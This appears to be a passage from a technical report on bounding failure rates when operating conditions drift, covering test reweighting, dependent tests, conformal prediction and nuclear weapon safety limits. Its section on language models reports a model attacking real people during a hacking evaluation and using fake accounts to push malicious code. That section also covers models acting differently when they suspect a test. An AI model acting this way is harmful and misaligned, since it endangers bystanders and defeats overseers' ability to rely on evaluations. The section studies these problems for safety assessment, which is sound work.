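But testers may not know which class will become more common. Once class 3 has its extra tests, the worst case is a rise in class 1 from 7.8% to 17.8%, which multiplies the bound by about 2.3. Bishop and Povyakalo print the result as 0.0022, but their formula gives 0.00228, which rounds to 0.0023. Adding 300 tests to every class, or 1,500 in total, would keep the original bound for any change in which no class gains more than ten percentage points.

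Even fewer extra tests are enough if the rare classes stay fairly rare. Bishop and Povyakalo imagine 50 very infrequent classes in a plan of 4,600 tests. Giving each class at least five tests adds at most 250. This protects the bound of one in a thousand as long as none of these classes exceeds about 0.1% of demands. Without such a minimum, the bound could become a hundred times weaker if a class that engineers estimated at one in a million demands really made up one in 10,000.

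If engineers know nothing about the mix except that no class will exceed a share w, each class needs

(w / target) × ln(1/α)

tests. For a target of one in a thousand at 99% confidence, that is about 920 tests per class if no class can exceed 20% of demands. If any class might make up all of them, it is 4,600 per class, and the system then has to meet the target in each class separately.

### Changes inside a class

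All these figures depend on the assumption that the failure probability within each class stays the same. An earlier method, in Bishop's *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, shows how this assumption can fail. Bishop divided a program's code into segments, rather than its demands into classes, and compared how often each segment ran in testing and in use.

One example is a program with a common part and two branches, all three ten lines long. The tests take one branch 99% of the time and the other 1%. If the program uses both branches equally in operation, the rarely tested branch runs 50 times as often as it did in testing. Averaged over all possible fault locations, the bound rises by a factor of about 17. If the tests had used the branches equally, the average bound would have been the same for any split in operation.

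Bishop acknowledged that the method can be challenged. A segment may run as often as before but receive more of the values that make it fail, and counting executions would not reveal the change. The same can happen within a demand class. For example, a rainy winter can make road signs harder to read at night.

### When one failure makes the next more likely

The correction for a new mix still treats the tests as independent draws. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, replaced this assumption with a model that Klotz published in 1973. The model has two parameters. The overall failure probability is x, and the probability that a failure follows another failure is λ. For the overall rate to stay at x, the probability that a failure follows a success must be (1 − λ)x/(1 − x). The probability of passing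 n tests in a row is then

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals x, the results are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is greater than x, failures come in runs with an average length of 1/(1 − λ). A long series of passes is then good evidence that runs rarely begin, but gives little evidence about how long a run would last. The number of tests needed to support a bound grows in proportion to the average length of a run.

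For a failure probability of one in 10,000 at 99% confidence, the formula gives these figures:

| Chance that a failure follows a failure (λ) | Average run of failures | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (independent) | 1 | 46,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 92,000 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 460,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4.6 million |
| 1 | Endless | No number is enough |

In the extreme case, where λ equals 1, every test has the same result as the first. A system with a failure probability of one in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests, so thousands of passed tests provide no more evidence than one.

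Moderate dependence does much less harm. In the earlier example with snowy road signs, one failure raised the chance of another, λ, to 0.1, so testers would need only about 11% more tests. But that figure understates the problem with snow, because dependence in the Klotz model reaches back only one demand, while a snowstorm can affect thousands. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that the model can't represent seasonal weather or software updates that change the failure rate.

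### Passed tests that lower confidence

Testers rarely know λ, so Salako and Zhao let them state how much they doubt independence. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, testers state a few beliefs, such as "I am 75% confident that the system fails less than once in 100,000 demands". The method then finds the most pessimistic complete set of beliefs that fits these statements and updates it with the test results. This gives the lowest confidence consistent with the stated beliefs and the test results.

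Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, began with someone who holds the belief just quoted and wants to support a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. Confidence in the target rises at first as the system passes its tests. But if the person gives any weight to positive dependence, that confidence eventually falls towards zero, even if the system never fails.

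This happens because a very long series of passes is unlikely even for a good system. A system that fails once in 100,000 demands, independently, has less than a 1% chance of passing 500,000 tests. A system that just misses the target, with λ equal to 1, still has a 99.99% chance of passing them all. A longer series therefore favours the pessimistic explanation more strongly.

The result makes more sense if we read perfect dependence as a fault in the testing itself, such as an oracle that misses a kind of failure or a test generator that never produces the hard inputs. Running more tests with the same set-up can't reveal either fault. Testers need a different kind of evidence, which they could get by planting known faults in the software and checking whether the tests catch them.

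Salako and Zhao also considered a reactor protection system that may be simple enough to contain no faults at all. In this case further passes never lower confidence, because a perfect system would produce them too. But confidence can't rise above a ceiling of approximately

θ / (θ + φ)

where θ is the initial confidence that the system has no faults, and φ is the initial probability of positive dependence. With θ at 70% and φ at 5%, the ceiling is about 93%, however many tests the system passes. To reach 99%, the assessor would have to reduce φ to about 0.7% before testing began.

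Their results for 100,000 passed tests show how much it matters whether the system could be fault-free. If it could be, and the tests are independent, the 99% bound on its failure probability is 0.000037. If the assessor can expect no better than one failure in 100,000 demands, the bound with independent tests is 0.000047. But a 0.35% chance of positive dependence between tests raises that bound about 2,000-fold, to 0.1.

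These are worst cases, because the method puts all the doubt where it weakens the bound most. An assessor who could show that failures never come in long runs would get a much better bound. Doubts about negative dependence, where a failure makes another less likely, have almost no effect when the system passes every test.

Surprisingly, a few failures can help, because if a system fails once and then passes the next test, λ can't be 1, which rules out the most pessimistic explanation. With enough further passes, confidence can approach certainty. This is of little use for a reactor protection system, since engineers would repair the fault and begin a new series of tests.

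### Forecasting rare failures of language models

The gap between testing and use is unusually wide for language models. Developers typically test a behaviour with hundreds or thousands of queries, while the models answer billions a day. If a model passes 1,000 tests, the standard formula gives an upper bound on its failure rate of about one in 330 queries, at 95% confidence. At a billion queries a day, even a failure rate of one in a million would mean a thousand failures daily.

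Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test by measuring a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. The same query can produce different answers, so one that the model refuses nearly every time may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small sample of queries to estimate how much worse the worst query might be in a larger one.

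Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Statistical theory suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. From 1,000 queries, for example, they can estimate the elicitation probability that only one query in 100,000 exceeds.

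In their main test, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking for instructions to make it. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000.

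That is useful for deciding whether to release a model, but it is much looser than a safety target requires. The average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

The forecasts also assume that test queries and queries in use come from the same distribution. The factor S can partly correct for a difference between the two. If no kind of query is more than S times as common in use as in testing, then queries above any given elicitation probability are also at most S times as common. A developer who expects n queries can therefore forecast for S × n queries from the test distribution. If S is 51, a forecast for 100,000 queries becomes one for about five million, which requires extending the line much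 further beyond the data.

This correction does not cover new kinds of query or people who reword their queries after each refusal. Jones and colleagues limited their misuse tests to adversaries who do not adapt.

### Models that suspect a test

A language model can also behave differently when a situation looks like a test. Its failure rate in testing may then not hold in real use, even if the topics and tasks match perfectly and no outside attacker is involved.

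The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests new models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Overseers typically have one model review another's actions and written reasoning. If these reviews reveal less, overseers will also find it harder to notice when a model suspects it is being tested.

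A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently. Anthropic has tried to measure when it does, using tools that read a model's internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that reviewers scored each transcript of an automated audit by whether signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice. They found such a connection in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema notes that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

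Bishop and Povyakalo's factor shows how much this could matter if "looks like a test" and "looks real" are treated as two demand classes. Suppose a model passes 4,600 tests, 95% of which look like tests to it, and everything looks real in use. The "looks real" class then makes up 5% of the tests and all of the demands in use, so S is 20. Only the 230 tests that looked real count, and the bound on the failure rate at 99% confidence weakens from one in a thousand to one in 50. If every test looked like a test, there would be no evidence about real use. If the model behaved the same way in both classes, its failure rate would not change, but the developer would need separate evidence of this.

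Models do not always behave better when they are aware of being tested. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unrelated to the task. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated as part of the test, and gave invalid reasons for this conclusion.

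A mistaken belief that the situation was simulated, which might not arise in ordinary use, can't explain all of the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results for models from other companies, and recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

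Good behaviour in tests is just as hard to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being tested. Improved training would probably have lowered the failure rate in use too, but if the models behaved better because they knew they were being tested, that rate may be no lower than before and the better test results make it harder to see. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) says that test awareness may be more common than the company believes, and lists this as a limitation of its risk assessment.

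Testers could separate the two explanations by comparing a model's failure rates on matched cases that it does and does not classify as tests. But as models get better at recognising tests, fewer cases will fall in the second group. Showing with 99% confidence that the failure probability in that group is below one in a million takes about 4.6 million failure-free cases. If only 5% of cases fell in that group, testers would have to run about 92 million to get that many.

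## What can be guaranteed when conditions drift or are new?

If conditions change in ways the tests did not cover, engineers can guarantee a failure rate only by making assumptions about the change or by collecting correct answers under the new conditions. Some methods keep the long-run error rate on target under any drift, but they allow errors to cluster. A system can also monitor its inputs and decline the doubtful ones, but then its safety depends on whatever handles the inputs it declines.

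### Where reweighting fails

Reweighting test results to match a new mix of inputs can't help with kinds of input the tests left out. It also can't help if the correct answers change but the mix of inputs doesn't, because every density ratio is then 1 and the results stay the same.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that learning can fail even when the correct answer for each input stays the same. In its example, the inputs are finely spaced points along a line. The training data contain only odd-numbered points, where the correct answer is always "no". In use, the system receives only even-numbered points, where the correct answer is always "yes". A classifier that always answers "no" makes no errors on the training data and is wrong on every demand. Odd and even points are about equally common in any long stretch of the line, so a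 simple comparison of the training inputs with those in use would not reveal the shift.

The example is artificial, but photographs pose a similar problem. Two photographs are almost never identical, so knowing that identical inputs keep the same answer helps little with a new one. The paper proves that even when identical inputs keep the same answer and the new inputs are similar to the old ones, no learning algorithm is guaranteed to succeed without correct answers from the new conditions. It also describes pairs of tasks whose data look the same, but where reweighting greatly reduces errors in one and greatly increases them in the other.

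### An error bound with a hidden term

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on a classifier's error rate in new conditions. Let ε_old(h) and ε_new(h) be the error rates of a classifier h in the old and new conditions. Let h* be the classifier of the same type with the lowest total error across both, and call that total λ. Then

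ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + D + λ

where D is the largest difference, between the old and new conditions, in how often any two classifiers of this type disagree.

In the new conditions, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most D higher than in the old conditions, where they could disagree only if at least one of them was wrong. Adding these rates proves the bound.

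Engineers can estimate D without knowing any correct answers, since they only need to compare classifiers with each other. They can train another classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and take its success as a sign that D is large. But λ includes the error of h* in the new conditions, which they can't measure without correct answers from those conditions. It is often reasonable to assume that λ is small. For example, a spam filter can move to a new user because people mostly agree about what is spam. The assumption fails in the example with odd and even points, where the old error is zero and D is small, but λ is close to 1.

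Even if λ were zero, the bound would be too loose for a strict safety target, because estimating D from samples adds a margin of error. For a simple type of classifier (10 on a standard complexity measure), a million unlabelled inputs from each set of conditions leave a margin of about 7 percentage points at 95% confidence. Reducing the margin to one in a million would take about 12 quadrillion inputs from each set.

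### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A system could instead learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs and decline them. Fang, Li and Liu (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that a system cannot learn to do this in several general settings. The developer has examples of familiar inputs but none of the unfamiliar ones, which could be almost anything. If familiar and unfamiliar sources can produce the same input, no detector can always tell which source it came from. Fang and colleagues add that some of their theorems' conditions may not hold in practice.

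Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found that detection is learnable if every unfamiliar input differs from every familiar one by more than a fixed distance. The detector can then work by accepting only inputs within that distance of a known example. A lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough, because infinitely many boundaries between the two fit any finite set of examples. To know in advance how many examples are enough, the developer also needs a limit on how widely the familiar inputs vary.

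Engineers would have to show that such a gap exists. Snow covers a road sign gradually, so there may be no gap between a familiar sign and an unreadable one. Detectors can also fail where a gap exists. Garov and Chaudhuri give ImageNet and ImageNet-O as an example of well-separated collections, but the DenseNet-121 classifier described earlier could not tell them apart better than chance.

### Conformal prediction with nine cases

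Conformal prediction adds a margin to a model's predictions so that the true answer falls inside it at a chosen rate. Suppose a delivery robot predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second. Its engineers test the model on nine cases it was not trained on and find errors of 4, 7, 9, 12, 15, 18, 22, 30 and 41 centimetres. They draw a circle with a radius of 41 centimetres around each new prediction.

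If the new case comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the ten. It therefore has a 1 in 10 chance of being the largest, and the circle contains the pedestrian 90% of the time. For n held-out cases and an allowed miss rate α, the radius is the k-th smallest error, where

k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

The method works with any model, though a worse model produces larger circles. It requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy this.

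The 90% is an average over all conditions, so the circle could contain nearly every pedestrian in dry weather and miss most of them in snow. It is also an average over the possible sets of held-out cases, so the actual coverage varies with the set the engineers draw. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) gives the distribution of the actual coverage for one particular set. For a miss rate of one in a million, the method needs at least 999,999 held-out cases to produce a finite circle. With exactly that many, there is a 37% chance that the actual miss rate is above one in a million. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about three million cases, the same number as ordinary failure-free testing requires.

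### Correcting for known shifts and slow drift

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method that weights each held-out case by its density ratio. If two of the nine cases were rainy and rain is twice as common in use, each rainy case gets a weight of 2 and each dry case a weight of 5/7. The new case also gets a weight, and the method treats its unknown error as infinite. A rainy new case carries 2/11, or 18%, of the total weight, which is more than the allowed 10%, so no finite circle is large enough.

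This method requires accurate density ratios and unchanged correct answers for each input. For drift of an unknown form, Barber and colleagues fix the weights in advance, for example by giving older cases less weight. If the cases are independent, coverage falls short of its target by at most

2 × (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of case i, and dᵢ is the total variation distance between the conditions of case i and those of the new case. This distance is the most that the probability of any event can differ between the two sets of conditions.

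Suppose there are 99 held-out cases, and the distance grows by 0.001 with each step back in time. With equal weights, coverage could fall by up to 9.9 points, from 90% to about 80%. If the weight shrinks by 5% with each step back, coverage could fall by at most 3.7 points. But the weights then add up to only about 19 cases, which makes the radius less precise. Giving every case a weight of zero would remove the loss, but the circle would be infinite.

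A loss of 3.7 points may be acceptable for a 90% target, but it would be far too large for a target of one in a million. Engineers also can't measure the distance to future conditions. Barber and colleagues recommend the weighted method when people have some prior idea of how conditions change, and call the guarantee meaningless if the bound is very large. In their test on Australian electricity data, the standard method's coverage stayed far below 90% for a long stretch, while the weighted method kept coverage close to the target.

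### Adjusting after every mistake

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid assumptions about the drift by changing the margin after each case. Let αₜ be the miss rate the method aims for on case t, and let errₜ be 1 if the margin misses the true answer and 0 otherwise. The next setting is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where α is the long-run target and γ is the size of the adjustment. In their experiments, α is 10% and γ is 0.005. A miss then lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next margin, and a hit raises αₜ by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel out one miss. If αₜ falls below zero, the margin becomes infinite and the next case can't be a miss.

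Because of this rule, αₜ can never go far outside the range from 0 to 1, so the misses have to average out. Over T cases, the actual miss rate differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

With the paper's settings and α₁ at 10%, the miss rate over T cases differs from the target by at most 181/T. After 1,000 cases the miss rate could still be as high as 28%, but after 18,100 it is within one percentage point of the target. This bound holds however conditions change, even if an attacker chooses the inputs.

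Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks. They highlight four stocks for which a fixed setting clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method kept coverage close to 90% over two-year periods. It needs the true answer after every case, which is easy to get for stock prices. A hospital may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and may never find out for patients who don't return.

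### Twenty-three misses in a row

Even if the long-run average miss rate is correct, misses can cluster at the worst moment. If αₜ starts at 10%, the adaptive rule allows up to 23 misses in a row before the margin becomes infinite. A robot that makes eight predictions a second could misjudge a pedestrian's position for nearly three seconds, long enough to hit someone. After another 207 correct predictions, or about 26 seconds, its miss rate over the whole period would be exactly 10%. Such a cluster is most likely when people start moving in unfamiliar ways, which may also be when a collision is most likely.

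With a target of one in a million and the same γ, a single miss would make the margin infinite for about a million cases. The long-run average would be on target, but the robot would have no usable predictions during that time.

*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) criticises a related method for limiting only the average number of safety violations over time, and aims instead to limit the probability of a violation at each step. A per-step limit can still be a weak guarantee if the steps are short. At eight steps a second, a 1% limit would allow an average of about five violations a minute.

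### Planning with a visible sign of the shift

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, set their target for a whole trip and assume that the system can observe a quantity that indicates how conditions have changed, such as traffic density. A generative model learns how prediction errors depend on this quantity. During a trip, the vehicle measures the quantity, generates matching artificial errors, and uses them to set its safety margins. It then widens the margins to allow for mistakes in the generative model.

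They tested this in a simulated two-lane corridor, where a vehicle had to avoid two moving obstacles. Across ten environments, the obstacles drifted sideways by increasing amounts, and the vehicle measured their average sideways speed. The generative model learned from five of them. With the widened margins, the predictions met their 90% coverage target in all ten environments, and the vehicle almost always avoided collisions. Margins from fixed calibration data led to frequent collisions when the vehicle planned its whole route at the start. Replanning at every step prevented many of them, even where coverage was poor.

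The guarantee requires an upper bound on the remaining difference between the generative model and reality. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that determining this difference requires prior knowledge, and for new environments they estimate it from similar ones. Four of the five new environments in their test fell between environments the model had learned from, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of change. The guarantee also requires the planner to find a safe route at every step, and a wide margin may leave no safe route in a narrow street.

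### Monitoring for changed answers

*Available Guardrails* shows that a monitor may often miss a change in which answers are correct. The experiment tested five trained classifiers of user requests, 30 times each. To imitate the change, the researchers turned some of the classifiers' confident correct answers into errors without altering the requests. Their monitor checked for changes at 40 points and received correct answers for 5% of the traffic. Within 2,000 probes, it detected a 2.5% change only 11.3% of the time. If people label 5% of 2,000 requests, a change of this size adds only two or three errors to the 100 labelled ones, and that increase is hard to tell from chance.

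When the change affected 5% of outcomes, recalibrating the system on new labels raised its precision to 91.3%. However, the system then answered only 51.7% of requests.

The repair described earlier reweighted the data for a higher share of out-of-scope requests, using the exact new share. In practice, developers have to estimate that share. With estimated weights, the system answered 68.7% of requests, compared with 45.5% with exact weights, but its precision was 86.7%, below the study's usual target of 90%. A developer who looked only at how many requests the system answered would have preferred the less accurate repair.

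Random checks are especially slow at finding rare failures. If people check a random 5% of demands, they miss an average of 19 failures before finding one, whatever the failure rate. This may be acceptable for misfiled requests, but not if each failure could kill someone. Failures that are obvious when they happen, such as crashes, don't need a random check, but people notice them only after the harm has happened.

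### A shield for insulin decisions

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested a monitor that checks recommended insulin doses and meals before simulated diabetes patients follow them. The recommendations came from eight algorithms trained to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre while limiting a measure of risk. Patients were grouped by age and type of treatment. Each algorithm learned from one patient per group and then treated nine new patients.

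Seven of the algorithms kept glucose in range 83% to 89% of the time for the training patients, but only 74% to 78% for the new ones. The eighth kept it in range less than 40% of the time for both groups. Meeting a safety limit during training therefore did not ensure that an algorithm would meet it for other patients.

The researchers then added a shield, which predicts how a patient's glucose would respond to each likely recommendation. It discourages any recommendation that it predicts would take glucose below 80, leaving a margin of 10 above the clinical limit. If the predictor overestimates glucose by more than 10 with probability at most α, a recommendation that passes the check takes the patient below the limit with probability at most α. But engineers still have to show that the predictor is this reliable for new patients.

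For type 2 patients with insulin pumps, the shield increased time in range by about 14 points for two algorithms and by 2 to 13 points for the others. For type 1 patients, six algorithms improved by 3 to 8 points and two got very slightly worse. For type 2 patients without pumps, all eight improved, but three produced larger swings in glucose.

A simpler shield with fixed rules often did worse than no shield. It responded to high glucose with large insulin doses, which could make glucose fall too low. It then recommended food, which raised glucose again. The fixed rules could help when the underlying algorithm was very poor.

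The predictive shield has gaps too. It makes risky recommendations less likely but doesn't rule them out. It also stops checking predictions when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small errors there made it recommend food repeatedly. The patient therefore depends on the original algorithm for part of the range below the clinical limit. Below 60, a fixed rule blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrates.

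### What declining adds to a safety target

Suppose a system hands over to a fallback, such as a human or a simpler controller, whenever its monitor raises an alarm. Then

failure probability = P(system acts and fails) + P(handover) × P(fallback fails, given a handover)

Suppose a system fails once in a thousand demands, and its monitor catches 99% of those failures in advance. The missed failures then occur in one in 100,000 demands. If the monitor hands over 2% of all demands to a fallback that fails on one in a thousand of them, the fallback adds two failures in 100,000. The total is three in 100,000, about 33 times better than without the monitor. Catching every failure in advance would reduce the total only to two in 100,000. Reducing it further would require fewer alarms or a more reliable fallback.

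For the first term, engineers need to know what share of the system's failures the monitor catches. Its success at spotting unfamiliar inputs is a poor substitute, because the system can also fail on familiar-looking inputs, and the monitor may have trouble with the same inputs as the system. The shares also depend on the operational profile. If snow becomes ten times as common, both terms may rise, so engineers still need to state the conditions behind a target when they use a monitor.

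### When declining is unsafe

Declining protects people only if there is a safe alternative. A reactor's protection system can shut the reactor down, but an aircraft's flight control system can't stop working in mid-air. In diabetes care, doing nothing is still a decision, because the patient's glucose keeps changing. A driverless car can stop, but stopping on a freeway or in front of an ambulance is dangerous. A human who takes over may need several seconds to understand the situation.

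Shifted conditions can also trigger many handovers at once. After exact reweighting, the classifier in *Available Guardrails* declined 54.5% of requests. A team staffed for 5% would have received about 11 times as many requests as it could handle. Waymo's remote staff faced a similar problem during the San Francisco power cut. The fallback may therefore fail much more often when the system most needs it than on an ordinary day.

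The fallback may be no more trustworthy than the system it replaces. Tabbara and colleagues studied a controller that switches to a learned safety controller when a conformal lower limit on predicted safety falls to zero. They acknowledge that the safety controller is not guaranteed to be safe. Switching also takes the system into situations that differ from those in the calibration data, so the original guarantee may no longer apply. They therefore run the complete system, including its switches, from randomly chosen starting points and check whether each run stays safe to the end. This guarantee also covers the fallback, but only if the starting points in use come from the same distribution as those tested.

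## How does nuclear weapon safety set a number for accidents?

The US rules for nuclear weapons set a number for accidents by limiting the probability of a nuclear detonation once an accident has happened. In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee of officials that set requirements for new weapons, issued two limits on the probability of accidental nuclear detonation: one in a billion per weapon lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million per accident. Engineers could not establish either number by testing. Instead, they designed weapons that a fire or crash should disable before it could set them off. This is possible because nobody needs a weapon to work after a crash.

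### One in a million of what?

Before 1968, a typical requirement allowed a one-in-a-million probability of a premature nuclear detonation during storage, transport and handling. Stevens, who led the nuclear safety department at Sandia National Laboratories from 1968, explains in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001) that this number had no unit, such as per weapon or per accident. Sandia is responsible for the overall safety of US nuclear weapons, and its designers had meant one in a million for one weapon in one accident. If the limit applied to each weapon in the stockpile instead, a stockpile of 10,000 would carry a risk of about one in 100 that a weapon would go off somewhere, which Walske considered politically unacceptable.

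Other figures were just as hard to compare. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes an early military study that recommended a maximum annual risk of one in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 for atomic bombs. Another study gave the risk per lifetime for weapons in storage and per decade for weapons loaded on aircraft. Some agencies included the chance of an accident in their calculations, while others assumed that one had occurred.

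Walske's letter of 14 March 1968 gave each limit a unit and a set of conditions. Ullrich (2017), in *Turning Point*, reproduces the definitions:

- In a normal environment, a weapon has to survive with no loss of reliability. The probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion per weapon lifetime.
- In an abnormal environment, a weapon need not stay fully reliable, but it has to stay safe. The limit is one in a million per exposure or accident.

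*The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) lists lightning, fuel fires and submersion among the abnormal environments. Both limits remain in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), as amended in 2021.

The limits apply only to detonations caused by component malfunctions, without an arming signal. The manual also requires measures against deliberate misuse, but the two numerical limits don't cover misuse or the scattering of plutonium. Bombers carrying four nuclear weapons each crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968, and both crashes spread radioactive material. Neither would have counted as a failure under Walske's limits, because there was no nuclear detonation.

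### A target that starts with the accident

The limit for abnormal environments is a conditional target, meaning a safety target that applies given that a stated kind of condition has occurred, however rare that condition is. Let m be the average number of accidents per weapon lifetime. For a weapon that just meets both limits,

probability of detonation per lifetime ≈ 1 in a billion + m × (1 in a million)

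Because the target is conditional, the designer doesn't need to know m. If Walske had instead limited the total risk from accidents to one in a billion per lifetime, the required design would depend on m. The table compares the two rules for some assumed accident rates.

| Assumed accidents per weapon lifetime (m) | Lifetime risk from accidents if the weapon just meets Walske's limit | Limit per accident needed to keep that risk at one in a billion |
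|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million |

If the air force began to fly its weapons more often, m could rise from its value in the first row to its value in the last. An unchanged weapon built for the first row would then exceed the total limit by a factor of 100. It would still comply with Walske's rule, but the risk to the public would be 100 times higher, so somebody has to control the number of accidents too. The United States did this the day after the Thule crash, when it stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air.

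The factor of 1,000 between Walske's two limits is not a density ratio, because one limit is per weapon lifetime and the other is per accident. Comparing them requires a value for m, the number of accidents per lifetime. At one accident per 1,000 lifetimes, for example, the limits allow equal risk from normal and abnormal environments.

A conditional target can still depend on the mix of cases that meet its condition. If the one-in-a-million limit is an average over all accidents, and one accident in 1,000 combines a long fire with a lightning strike, the target would allow one in 1,000 of those accidents to cause a detonation. Weaver interprets the limit more strictly, as applying to every type of accident, so the mix of accidents doesn't matter either.

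A weapon contains ordinary high explosive around its nuclear material, and an impact or fire might detonate that explosive. Walske also set a limit for this event in a rule from April 1968, which the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reprints. If the explosive detonates from any one point, the probability of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. This target is conditional too, and because it applies to any point, designers have to consider the most dangerous one.

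### Goldsboro and Bunker Hill

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One broke apart on impact. The other came down by parachute with little damage, but Weaver reports that the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of its four safety mechanisms. Sandia engineer Parker Jones later described the fourth, a switch set to "safe", as "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch", and noted that shorted wires or human error had turned on such switches during other flights. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Issues, 1957-1986* (2014) adds that both bombs were in the "safe" position but the force of the crash started mechanical actions in them.

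Safety sensors of that period allowed arming only after detecting a suitable acceleration or air pressure. They could distinguish a falling bomb from one in storage, but not an accidental drop from a deliberate one. Counting four safety mechanisms therefore overstated the protection, because a single fall could defeat several of them.

On 8 December 1964, a B-58 bomber with five nuclear weapons was taxiing on ice at Bunker Hill air base in Indiana when the jet blast from the aircraft ahead helped push it off the taxiway. It hit a concrete box and caught fire, and parts of the weapons burned. Wolfgang explains that the bombs went through extreme cold and then intense heat. The designers had not foreseen this combination. Engineers could have added it to their list of accidents, but the next accident might have involved another unlisted combination.

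### Too few accidents and too many possible ones

By 1980 the United States had recorded 32 nuclear weapon accidents and no nuclear detonation. If those accidents had been a random sample of future accidents, they would have ruled out, at 95% confidence, only a detonation probability above about 9% per accident, which is about 90,000 times Walske's limit. The actual evidence is weaker, because several of the early accidents involved weapons without their nuclear material installed.

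Deliberate testing could not fill the gap. Supporting a one-in-a-million claim at 95% confidence would take about three million accident tests without a failure, and each test could destroy a weapon. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, adds that facilities for some of the required tests do not exist, and argues that no number of destructive tests would be enough because nobody knows all the accidents that could happen.

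Calculation was no easier. Stevens's department tried to list every way an electrical system could fail dangerously. They used the wiring of an imaginary electric stove so that a contractor could work on the problem without access to secrets. There were far too many possible failure paths to examine, even on Sandia's fastest scientific computer. Other analysts had reported failure probabilities as low as one in 100 billion, but Stevens objected that no accident data could support such numbers. He and a colleague at Sandia's Livermore site agreed not to put probabilities in their nuclear safety analyses.

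Experiments also showed that engineers had misunderstood how parts behave in accidents. According to Donnell, they had assumed that heat would open soldered joints and that a short circuit to ground would make a weapon useless. But some short circuits could cause further faults that made the weapon more dangerous. Between 1969 and 1972, Sandia heated the plastics that surround circuit boards. All the kinds tested could char and conduct electricity at certain temperatures and heating times, so current could flow between circuits that the wiring diagram showed as separate. Sandia urged the government to halt production of the warhead for the Walleye bomb, of which about five had been built, and engineers fitted fuses to prevent dangerous currents.

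### Strong links and weak links

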